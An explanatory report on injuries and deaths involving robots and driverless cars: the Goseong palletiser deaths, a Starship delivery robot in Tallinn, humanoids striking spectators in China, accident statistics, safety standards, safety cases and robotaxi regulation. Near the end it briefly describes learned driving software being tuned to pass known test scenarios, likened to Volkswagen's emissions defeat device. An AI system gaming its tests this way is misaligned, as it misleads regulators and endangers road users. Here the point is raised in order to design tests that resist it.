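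Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson tried to follow the existing standards in building their own system. Working with the Swedish research institute RISE, they trained a network to recognise authorised people at the entrance to a hazardous area. The best version was 97% accurate with a small group of people in an unchanging setting. At that accuracy, if 100 people approached the entrance each day, the network would make about three mistakes a day. Some would only lock out an authorised worker, but others could let an unauthorised person in. The project shows that developers can document a machine-learning system in the way the standards expect, but the network's accuracy is far too low for it to be the only protection.

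A learned policy, meaning a network that chooses the robot's movements, is easier to contain than a learned detector, because a safety-rated speed limit works the same way whatever software issues the commands. But the limits on contact assume a known tool and task, and a robot that chooses what to pick up can change both. If it picks up a knife, the contact area assumed in the calculation is wrong, even if the arm stays within its speed limit. Engineers could test for this by placing sharp objects among the robot's usual parts, with a dummy hand nearby, and counting how often the robot picks one up and moves it towards the hand.

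## Documented robot injuries and the part learned software played

In November 2023, an employee of a robotics company was checking a machine that stacked boxes of peppers on pallets at a packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, when its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt and fatally crushed his head and chest. The next day, the Yonhap news agency, citing police, reported that the robot had apparently "identified the man as a box", according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023). The death at first looked like the clearest case of a robot killing someone because its software had misidentified him.

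### The worker in Goseong

Police contradicted this account a day later. In *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim quotes the head of investigations at the local police station as saying that the robot had no advanced artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands. The box probably triggered the arm, since the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes.

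The officials did not name the type of sensor, but a very simple one would be enough. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a similar death at an Australian fertiliser factory. A worker entered the fenced area while a palletising robot still had power and accidentally triggered a light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped him against steel rollers.

If the police were right, learned software played no part in the Goseong death, so it was not a testing failure in this report's sense. The sensor correctly detected a box in front of it, but the robot had no function to check for a person before moving its arm. A learned box detector with perfect accuracy would also have started the arm.

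These were early findings, and police were still examining whether the machine was defective. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, later repeated the first version, that the robot mistook the man for a box, and dated the death to July 2023. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599* also keeps the claim that the robot could not tell him from the boxes, and gives the date as November 8. Kim's report places the death on the Tuesday evening, which was November 7.

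### A red light in Tallinn

The best evidence of a perception failure comes from a delivery robot that caused injuries to bus passengers without touching them. At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, the robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine of them were injured, according to the city's transport company in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Starship Technologies built the robot, which was operating for the delivery service Bolt.

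In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, blames the way the robot read the signals. He says that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused it, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where it stood. He adds that the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching. If so, the software treated an empty road as a reason to cross despite an unclear signal, which should have been enough to keep the robot on the kerb.

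This explanation is fairly credible because a manufacturer has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but Starship gave it before finishing its investigation. Aaviksoo also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. If he meant a broken part, the crash was at least partly a hardware fault. If he meant the software that reads traffic lights, learned perception very probably contributed, since developers usually train such software, although Starship has not said how it built its own.

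Starship could have tested a robot at the junction after dark and counted how often it read each signal correctly. It is unknown whether the company did so. Lit billboards near traffic lights are common in cities, although Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that Aaviksoo called such situations exceptional.

The transport company said that the robot "fled". According to Starship, in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, the robot contacted support staff, who moved it to the kerb, where it stayed for about ten minutes. The staff thought the situation was clear because the bus had left and no police had come. The bus had left because no passenger asked for an ambulance. A robot's cameras can hardly show people who have fallen inside a bus, so Starship's staff needed to call the bus company to learn whether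 anyone was hurt.

### Allegations without a finding

Starship also faces a lawsuit over an injury in Tempe, Arizona. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, alleges that one of its robots crossed in front of her on September 22, 2023, then reversed without warning as she walked behind it and knocked her down. She also claims that the robot ran into her again as she lay on the ground, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*. The police report records a cut about ten centimetres long on her arm. Starship disputes liability, arguing that she contributed to her injuries and already had some of her health problems.

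Perez blames the robot's software and sensors, but in her complaint she also accuses an unidentified remote operator of either failing to intervene or steering the robot into her. If the operator steered it, the perception software might have played no part. The robot's log should show whether a person or the software commanded the reverse. Either way, Starship could easily have tested this situation by having someone walk behind a robot that had just passed them.

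Supervision may also matter in the case, because Arizona requires an agent to actively monitor each delivery robot and be able to take control of it. Aaviksoo told ERR News after the Tallinn crash that constant monitoring was neither physically possible nor economically sustainable with several thousand robots worldwide. He was not talking about Arizona in 2023, so his statement does not prove a violation there.

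A chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a Moscow tournament in July 2022. Chess officials said that the boy had reached for the board before the arm finished its turn. Their explanation suggests that the robot could not respond safely when a child moved too early, but it does not establish whether the software that located the pieces was learned or whether it made an error. Testing the robot with a dummy finger on the board during its turn would have revealed the danger in either case.

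The lawsuit against Figure AI, a US developer of humanoid robots, concerns test findings rather than an injury to a person. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on November 21, 2025, claiming that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned that the robots were strong enough to "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). In the complaint, he bases this on forces produced during testing, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to The Rundown Robotics.

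Many factory robots could also fracture a skull, which is why they stand behind fences. A robot's strength becomes a testing problem when a company intends it to work among people but has not shown that its force is reliably limited. If Gruendel's account is right, Figure had the test result and disregarded it. Outsiders can almost never establish that a company has done this. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling.

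### Humanoids that hit spectators

Humanoid robots struck bystanders at four shows in China within seven months. The main sources are *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report on the industry in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊; the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which covers the case in Urumqi; and the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

| Date and place | Harm | Reported cause |
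|---|---|---|
| November 2025, science museum, Xiangyang | Girl of 5 kicked in the face; lost four teeth | Operator misjudged the distance |
| February 2026, shopping centre, Chengdu | Older person knocked down and bruised | Robot left its preset path, for reasons unknown |
| March 2026, shopping centre, Shaanxi | Child hit in the face by the robot's arm | Robot did not detect the child and kept dancing |
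| June 2026, amusement park, Urumqi | Boy kicked in the abdomen; not seriously hurt | Not established |

The Xiangyang case became widely known only in August 2026, when the girl's family was still seeking compensation. A staff member was controlling the robot with a remote when it moved forward and kicked her, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and that the robot was in a training and rehearsal phase, not a scheduled show (聯合新聞網's *看機器人表演竟被一腳踢掉4顆牙！5歲女童吃流質食物逾半年* (2026)). The family has asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody has produced them.

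In such a show, the operator typically selects a move, and software, which may well be learned, controls the robot's joints and keeps it upright. If the robot performed the kick that the operator selected, the software worked correctly, and the fault was in letting children stand within reach.

Of the four cases, Chengdu is the most suggestive of a software error, because the robot reportedly left its programmed path. A slipping foot, a wrong starting position or an accidental command could also explain this. The OECD's summary attributes the Shaanxi incident to an "AI malfunction", but a robot that plays back a fixed dance may have no function for detecting people, so the incident may not have involved a malfunction.

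A barrier would have prevented most or all of these injuries, whatever the software did. The magazine reports that there were no barriers in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi. It quotes an amusement park manager who says there is no common standard for operators or distances, and that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it. His own park clears the crowd before any large movement and has a safety attendant at each show.

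All four cases come from China, which analysts estimate accounted for more than 85% of about 15,000 humanoid installations worldwide in 2025 (SOL, *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China*, 2026). The cluster of reports there is therefore no evidence that Chinese robots or operators are unusually dangerous.

### Deaths without learned perception

Robots that follow fixed programs have killed far more people than learned software is known to have killed. The questions in the fixed-program cases are whether a fence kept people out, whether the power was off, and whether anyone checked before switching it back on.

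A British court has decided the case of Andrew Tibbott, 48, who died in April 2017 while trying to clean a sensor on a robotic packing line in West Yorkshire. The line had come with fencing and a system that cut the power when anyone stepped inside. The company had deliberately disabled or bypassed the line's safety systems within weeks of installation, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*.

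Ronald Adams, 63, died in April 2025 at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. His case may be similar, but most of the evidence so far consists of claims in a lawsuit. Adams was working on a machine that washes engine parts when the robot arm that loads it pinned him to a conveyor. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which relays reporting by the Detroit News, says his widow alleges that someone used a special key to bypass the machine's safety interlock, so that a person could enter while the arm could still move. The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. The machine's supplier, Fives Cinetic, says safe working procedures at Stellantis would have prevented the death.

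A worker had reported two days earlier that the robot system moved while in test mode. Even without knowing the cause, the plant could have kept people away from the arm until an engineer had explained the movement.

In September 2026 another man died in Goseong, at a food plant affiliated with Ottogi. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that staff stopped a palletising robot during a test, dealt with a fault, told everybody to leave and restarted it. They had not noticed that a contractor's employee was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. Police and the labour ministry are investigating.

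The usual protection is for each worker to put a personal padlock on the power switch and remove it only after coming out. A learned detector that searched camera images for people before every restart might also have saved this man. Even if it missed one person in 50, it would improve safety as long as the staff still looked for themselves. But if they came to trust the camera and stopped looking, as people often do with reliable automation, the plant could end up less safe than before.

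### What the death statistics can show

South Korea's labour ministry attributes 26 workplace deaths from 2014 to 2024 to industrial robots, an average of 2.4 a year. Segye Ilbo's analysis of ministry data finds that about 60% of the accidents happened during repair, inspection or preparation, and that in about 83% of those the robot had not been stopped:

0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50

About half of the accidents therefore happened because people did this work next to a robot that could still move. Better perception might have prevented some of them, but switching the robot off would have been cheaper and more reliable.

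The Korean figures reveal almost nothing about collaborative robots, which made up 1.5% of the country's installed robots in 2023. If they were exactly as deadly as other robots, and had held that share throughout, the expected number of deaths over the 11 years would be:

26 × 0.015 ≈ 0.4

The chance of seeing no deaths would then be e^−0.4, or about 67%. So even a record with no deaths from collaborative robots would not show that they are safer, and Segye Ilbo's figures do not show how many of the 26 involved them. Deaths are also the wrong measure for these robots, because an arm with limited force is more likely to bruise someone or break a finger than to kill, and a worker may never report such an injury.

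Jang Young-jae, an engineering professor at the South Korean university KAIST, told Segye Ilbo that working beside collaborative robots is the most dangerous thing in the world. He argued that a robot able to lift 10 kg weighs at least two tonnes. A typical collaborative arm weighs far less, so his warning applies much better to large industrial robots.

Segye Ilbo also reports that South Korea has 0.006 robot deaths a year per 1,000 robots, compared with 0.004 in the United States and 0.002 in Germany. If the Korean rate is based on the same 26 deaths, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.004 to 0.009. The Korean rate is probably higher than Germany's, but it may not be higher than the American rate. Countries may also count robot deaths differently.

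In the United States, at least 61 people died in robot-related accidents between 1992 and 2015, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. This total predates most robots with learned perception. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, warn that robots working close to people may pose different hazards from caged ones, so the older deaths are an uncertain guide to the dangers of newer robots.

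### Why accident records leave out software

Official records are designed to show the type of accident and workplace. 静岡労働局's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a Japanese labour office's list of deaths, includes a worker who leaned in to check a welding line and was caught between a transfer robot and a fixture. It gives the accident type as "caught" and the object responsible as "industrial robot". Those entries would be the same whether or not a learned detector had failed to detect the worker.

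The public list kept by OSHA, the US workplace regulator, has a similar gap. Its *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" give the date, the industry and a one-line description, but have no column for software. The keyword is also an unreliable filter, since the third result is an employee who died of natural causes. Fuller accounts help only a little. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces the description of a 2018 death, in which an employee adjusted a sensor, watched the robots complete two cycles, then stepped into one robot's space during the third. The description explains how the robot moved but not what its software had detected.

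A workplace inspector investigating a robot injury has to decide whether the employer provided guards and safe procedures. Finding a fault in learned software would require the robot's logs, the exact version of the software and an engineer able to test it. The manufacturer may be the only party with all of these, and may have retrained the software since the injury.

Suppose that learned software does contribute to some injuries, and that investigators identify its role in only 5% of them. The chance of finding no confirmed case among 58 such injuries is:

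0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05

The record contains no confirmed cases, but the true number could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost 60. Some accidents never reach an official record. After the Tallinn crash, Estonia's Transport Administration said it had no earlier casualties involving delivery robots on file, but that some might have gone unreported.

Counting official codes would hide the role of learned software, but counting entries in AI incident databases would tend to exaggerate it, because these databases are compiled by searching news stories for signs of AI. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the kick in Xiangyang to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed the person holding the remote.

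Regulators could fix much of this by asking on their forms whether software trained on data chose the movement or decided whether a person was present, which version was running, and whether the manufacturer has preserved the logs. Inspectors would often have to answer "unknown", but those answers would still show how many cases nobody had examined.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

The usual way to make a robot arm safe is to cut its power, and its brakes then hold it still. A two-legged humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so without power it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

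A rough calculation shows how hard. If a robot of height *L* topples like a rigid, uniform pole, its head reaches the floor at:

speed = √(3 × g × L)

For a robot 1.6 metres tall, about the height of the one in Chengdu, this speed is √(3 × 9.81 × 1.6) ≈ 6.9 m/s, or 15 mph. That is roughly ten times the contact speed calculated earlier for an arm touching a free hand. A real robot's legs would probably fold and soften the fall, but the fall could still badly injure a child.

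A humanoid robot could crouch or sit down before switching off. This takes time, and the motors and balance software must keep working, perhaps just after one of them has failed. If the balance software is learned, the emergency stop depends on a network whose rate of dangerous failure nobody can calculate from its parts. Keeping everyone farther away than the robot can fall or kick avoids the problem. That is easy at a show, but a humanoid meant to work beside people can't do its job at that distance.

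At a demonstration by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, an H1 humanoid began to thrash about while attached to a safety cable near its head. According to DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz*, the organisers explained that the cable had interfered with balance algorithms designed for a robot that could move freely. They also said that the robot was under control at all times and that nobody was in danger. The explanation is plausible, but robots under development often hang from such cables, and engineers could have found such a fault by pulling on one from several directions and watching how the robot responded.

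In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Because its scope is industrial, it would not cover robots in museums or shopping centres, and neither does ISO 10218. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want China to require safety assessments and accident reports for robots in public places, and common training standards for their operators.

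## Safety cases, standards and proof before deployment

European regulators already require cars to be assessed before they go on the road, much as experts want China to assess robots before they perform in public. In the United States, a carmaker can instead put a driverless car on the road after declaring that it meets federal standards, none of which covers how well the software drives. Engineers have written separate standards for developing such software and arguing that it is safe.

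### Three kinds of hazard

The International Organization for Standardization has a document for each of three reasons an automated car can injure someone: a part breaks, the design is inadequate even when everything works, or training left a weakness in a learned model.

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, such as a cracked sensor cable. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in situations where that could happen, and how easily a driver could keep control. Higher ratings require stricter development and testing. A driverless car has no driver to keep control, so its ratings tend to be high.

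ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and developers have to find as many of the unknown hazardous ones as they can. The standard is relevant to Cruise's robotaxi. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so a team that looked only for malfunctions could have approved the vehicle.

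ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers faults particular to machine learning, such as a training set with no examples of children in fog. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full standard. It overlaps with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when a system works as designed, such as a detector missing children in fog. ISO 21448 directs developers to find such scenarios, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the data and for how developers train and check the model.

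US law does not require companies to follow any of the three standards, and none of the standards sets a maximum crash rate. They govern how a company works, so a company could follow all three and still release a dangerous car.

### A safety case for one claim

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must address, but prescribes no road tests. It also requires an independent assessment, and after release the company must track indicators that would reveal a mistake in the argument.

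Suppose a developer claims that its car stops for pedestrians who cross midblock, outside a crosswalk, on streets with speed limits up to 45 mph. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect the person in time | Lidar detects a dummy at 100 metres on a dark track |
| The software recognises a pedestrian | It finds 99.5% of 20,000 pedestrians in held-out data |
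| The software predicts the crossing | It does so in all of 5,000 simulated crossings |
| The car stops | It makes 300 track runs at 45 mph without touching the dummy |

An assessor might first object to the number of track runs. By the rule of three, a system that completes 300 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If the fleet meets 1,000 such pedestrians a week, that rate would mean ten failures a week. The developer can answer this objection by doing more runs.

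The assessor then asks what the dummies were carrying and learns that their hands were empty. She puts a bicycle beside one and repeats the run. The software alternates between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", discards the tracking history at each change, and never predicts the crossing, so the car hits the dummy.

That single run defeats the claim, although all the evidence in the table is still true. The argument depended on the unstated assumption that the label would stay the same. The developer could narrow the claim to pedestrians with empty hands, but a car on a public street will also encounter pedestrians who are carrying things. The only useful answer is to change the software and repeat the tests.

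The assessor knew to try a bicycle because of the Tempe crash. In 2018, somebody would have had to think of it without that example. The company writing the safety argument also has an incentive to look for evidence that supports its argument.

### Do safety cases predict safety?

There is little evidence on whether independently reviewed safety cases reduce crashes. No published study appears to compare the crash rates of automated vehicles with and without one, and companies rarely publish a complete safety case. Waymo has a formal release review and a good injury record, but one company's record is not enough to determine which of its practices produced the result.

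Other industries have used safety cases for longer. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. But they can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger and that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its preparation. One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, but it shows that a completed safety case is weak evidence unless somebody tried hard to refute it.

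Regulators could collect better evidence by requiring each safety case to include predictions. If a company predicts one serious crash per 10 million miles and is right, the chance of five or more in the first 10 million is below 0.4%. After several years of data from a dozen companies, regulators would know whether the arguments that assessors rated highly also came with accurate predictions.

### Who must prove what before release

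| Regime | What happens before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | In force |
| California | The company obtains permits for testing and for driverless service | In force |
| UN regulation on automated driving | An authority audits the company and assesses its safety case | Not yet in force |
| EU type approval | An authority approves each type of vehicle | In force |
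| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises each type of self-driving vehicle | Passed in May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An outside body assesses certain learned safety functions | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |

The binding regulation that the UN forum voted for in June 2026, draft number 185, cannot take effect before late January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take about a month to come into force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a parallel text for a group of countries that includes the United States and China is only a template. The United States will almost certainly not copy it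 into law, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Both texts require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese official explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers may choose how to define the careful driver, and under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no single approach is presumed better. This leaves much to the assessor's judgment, because the same driving can be rated good or bad depending on the definition used, as in the Santa Monica collision.

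The European Union will probably add the UN regulation to its own approval system. For now, the EU limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 a year per model, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Britain's Act sets a similar standard of careful and competent human driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Because a company needs a permit to operate, the state could stop Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 and Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 without first proving a defect.

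For robots, the EU Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a system that keeps learning after it is installed in a factory. Manufacturers may dispute whether it covers a person detector whose training ends before sale, although such a detector can miss a kneeling worker just as easily.

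### The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors that contributed to the Tempe crash. In December 2019 it recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing a developmental system on public roads, and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators (NTSB, 2019).

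NHTSA (2020) declined three months later. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and considered voluntary reports the quickest way to make progress. This is reasonable up to a point, since collecting reports achieves little if nobody can tell a good one from a bad one. But a reviewer would not have needed an agreed metric to question Uber's reliance on a lone operator whom nobody checked.

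The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for either recommendation. It describes the voluntary reports as having very limited benefit, because NHTSA does not evaluate them and many lack meaningful technical information. It also gives no closing date for the NTSB's recommendation that Arizona require a risk plan from each developer and have experts review it before granting a permit. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024. Another developer has bought Uber's self-driving unit.

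In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a national review programme for automated vehicles that would also be voluntary, according to NACTO's *Cities deserve a say in AV STEP autonomous vehicle regulations*. TTD, a federation of transport unions, complained that the proposal ignored many of the NTSB's recommendations. NHTSA's reasoning had hardly changed in five years. It wrote that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist", in a passage later quoted by the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026).

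The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* now also advises authorities reviewing companies' self-assessments to check how well those companies have planned for school buses. Such a check might have prompted Waymo to test its August 2025 release more thoroughly.

### The Cybercab audit

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the vehicle met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

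A week later NHTSA sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, which Tesla must answer under oath. The hardest request for Tesla concerns the brake standard, which requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", as Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla certified the cars with temporary controls and then removed them. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) reports that the penalty of up to $139 million is for failing to answer properly, not for the car's design.

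Tesla self-certifies its vehicles, which involves no wait and no limit on how many it can deploy. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, instead applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. The exemption, which it received in July 2026, almost a year after applying, allows it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

A brake pedal is useless in a car with no driver, and in June NHTSA proposed updating the brake standard for automated vehicles. The proposal supports Tesla's pedal-free design more than its certification that the Cybercab meets current standards, because the agency says those standards remain in force until it finishes revising them. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety says no reasonable reading of the standards would make the Cybercab compliant. Koopman thinks regulators could take years to resolve such a dispute while the cars stay on the road, according to IBTimes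 Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

Tesla responded to NHTSA by an October 30 deadline and asked the agency to keep the entire response confidential. The only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA has not announced any violation. Tesla wants to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

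The audit concerns equipment, so Tesla could largely end the dispute by fitting a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and NHTSA would still not have checked whether the software stops for a pedestrian. By mid-November Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars moving at under 5 mph and injured nobody. The other four, whose descriptions Tesla redacted, involved test cars with a supervising driver, one travelling at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Nobody can judge from these reports whether the car is safe without knowing how many miles the cars had driven.

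### Bills in Congress

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley. As introduced, it would also require developers to prepare a safety case. If the law displaced California's permits without requiring NHTSA to review that case before release, no American authority would assess a robotaxi before it carried passengers.

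In the Senate, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal's Stay in Your Lane Act would require manufacturers to define an operational design domain and keep their vehicles inside it. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that either bill had become law.

### The dispute over prior approval

The best argument for prior approval is that it lets regulators act before anyone is hurt. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a test, and the company holds nearly all the evidence about its software. It has a reason to share that evidence while it needs the regulator's approval, but after a crash it has a motive to withhold it, as Cruise did. Recalls are an imperfect substitute because the first remedy may not work.

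The best argument against is that delay costs lives if the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Waymo's record of three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, against an expected 58 for human drivers, allows a rough estimate:

crashes avoided per million miles = (58 − 3) ÷ 271.3 ≈ 0.20

At two million miles a week, a six-month delay would remove 52 million miles of driving and allow about ten or eleven serious crashes that the system would have prevented. But a system that crashed twice as often as people would cause about 11 extra serious crashes over the same distance. On these numbers, a six-month review that caught every bad system would prevent about as many serious crashes as it allowed if about half of the systems submitted were that bad.

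Nobody knows the real share, and the argument about delay holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers, which the review is meant to establish. Waymo and Cruise both promised safer roads, but in San Francisco Waymo's crash record was better than that of human drivers and Cruise's was worse. Even if a new company's cars were as good as Waymo's, a fleet of 50, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would prevent only about a quarter of one serious crash in six months. Delay at the start therefore does little harm, while a fault that the review misses can injure more people as the fleet grows.

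Frequent software updates are a bigger problem. If a company releases software every six weeks and each review takes three months, the company will have replaced the software before the regulator finishes reviewing it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. Under the UN rules, authorities audit the company's methods, and the company must monitor its cars after release and report safety problems, so approval does not depend on a single version. That helps, but Waymo's formal release process did not stop its school-bus regression from reaching the road.

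A short set of tests for every release would be quicker, but companies might train their software to pass those tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. With machine learning, developers can do this unintentionally, because adjusting a model until it passes 50 known scenarios may improve it only on those 50. Regulators can reduce the risk by publishing the range of test conditions but choosing the exact speeds, positions and weather after the company submits its software.

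The Alliance objects that the UN rules do not define their confirmatory tests precisely. Companies need to know what behaviour counts as a pass, but some uncertainty about the exact scenarios makes it harder to train a car just to pass the tests. The Alliance also objects to a rule that would keep a car stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move, because help may be far away. That rule would have prevented Cruise's robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian, but it could leave a car stopped in a fast lane after a minor collision.

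Its most serious practical objection is that no authority yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the UN rules expect. The rules also set no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeals. An assessor who cannot judge the evidence would delay good systems and approve some bad ones, whose makers could then cite the official approval after a crash.

The Alliance nevertheless supports safety cases in principle, and suggests that NHTSA could check them through document reviews and audits without approving each vehicle in advance. This would meet much of what the NTSB requested in 2019. The remaining disagreement is over whether a company may carry passengers before anyone outside it has examined its safety case. An outside review is worth the delay for a first driverless service, when the fleet is small and has no record. For routine updates by a company with a long public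 record, audits and a few unpredictable tests would probably protect people better than a full approval each time.
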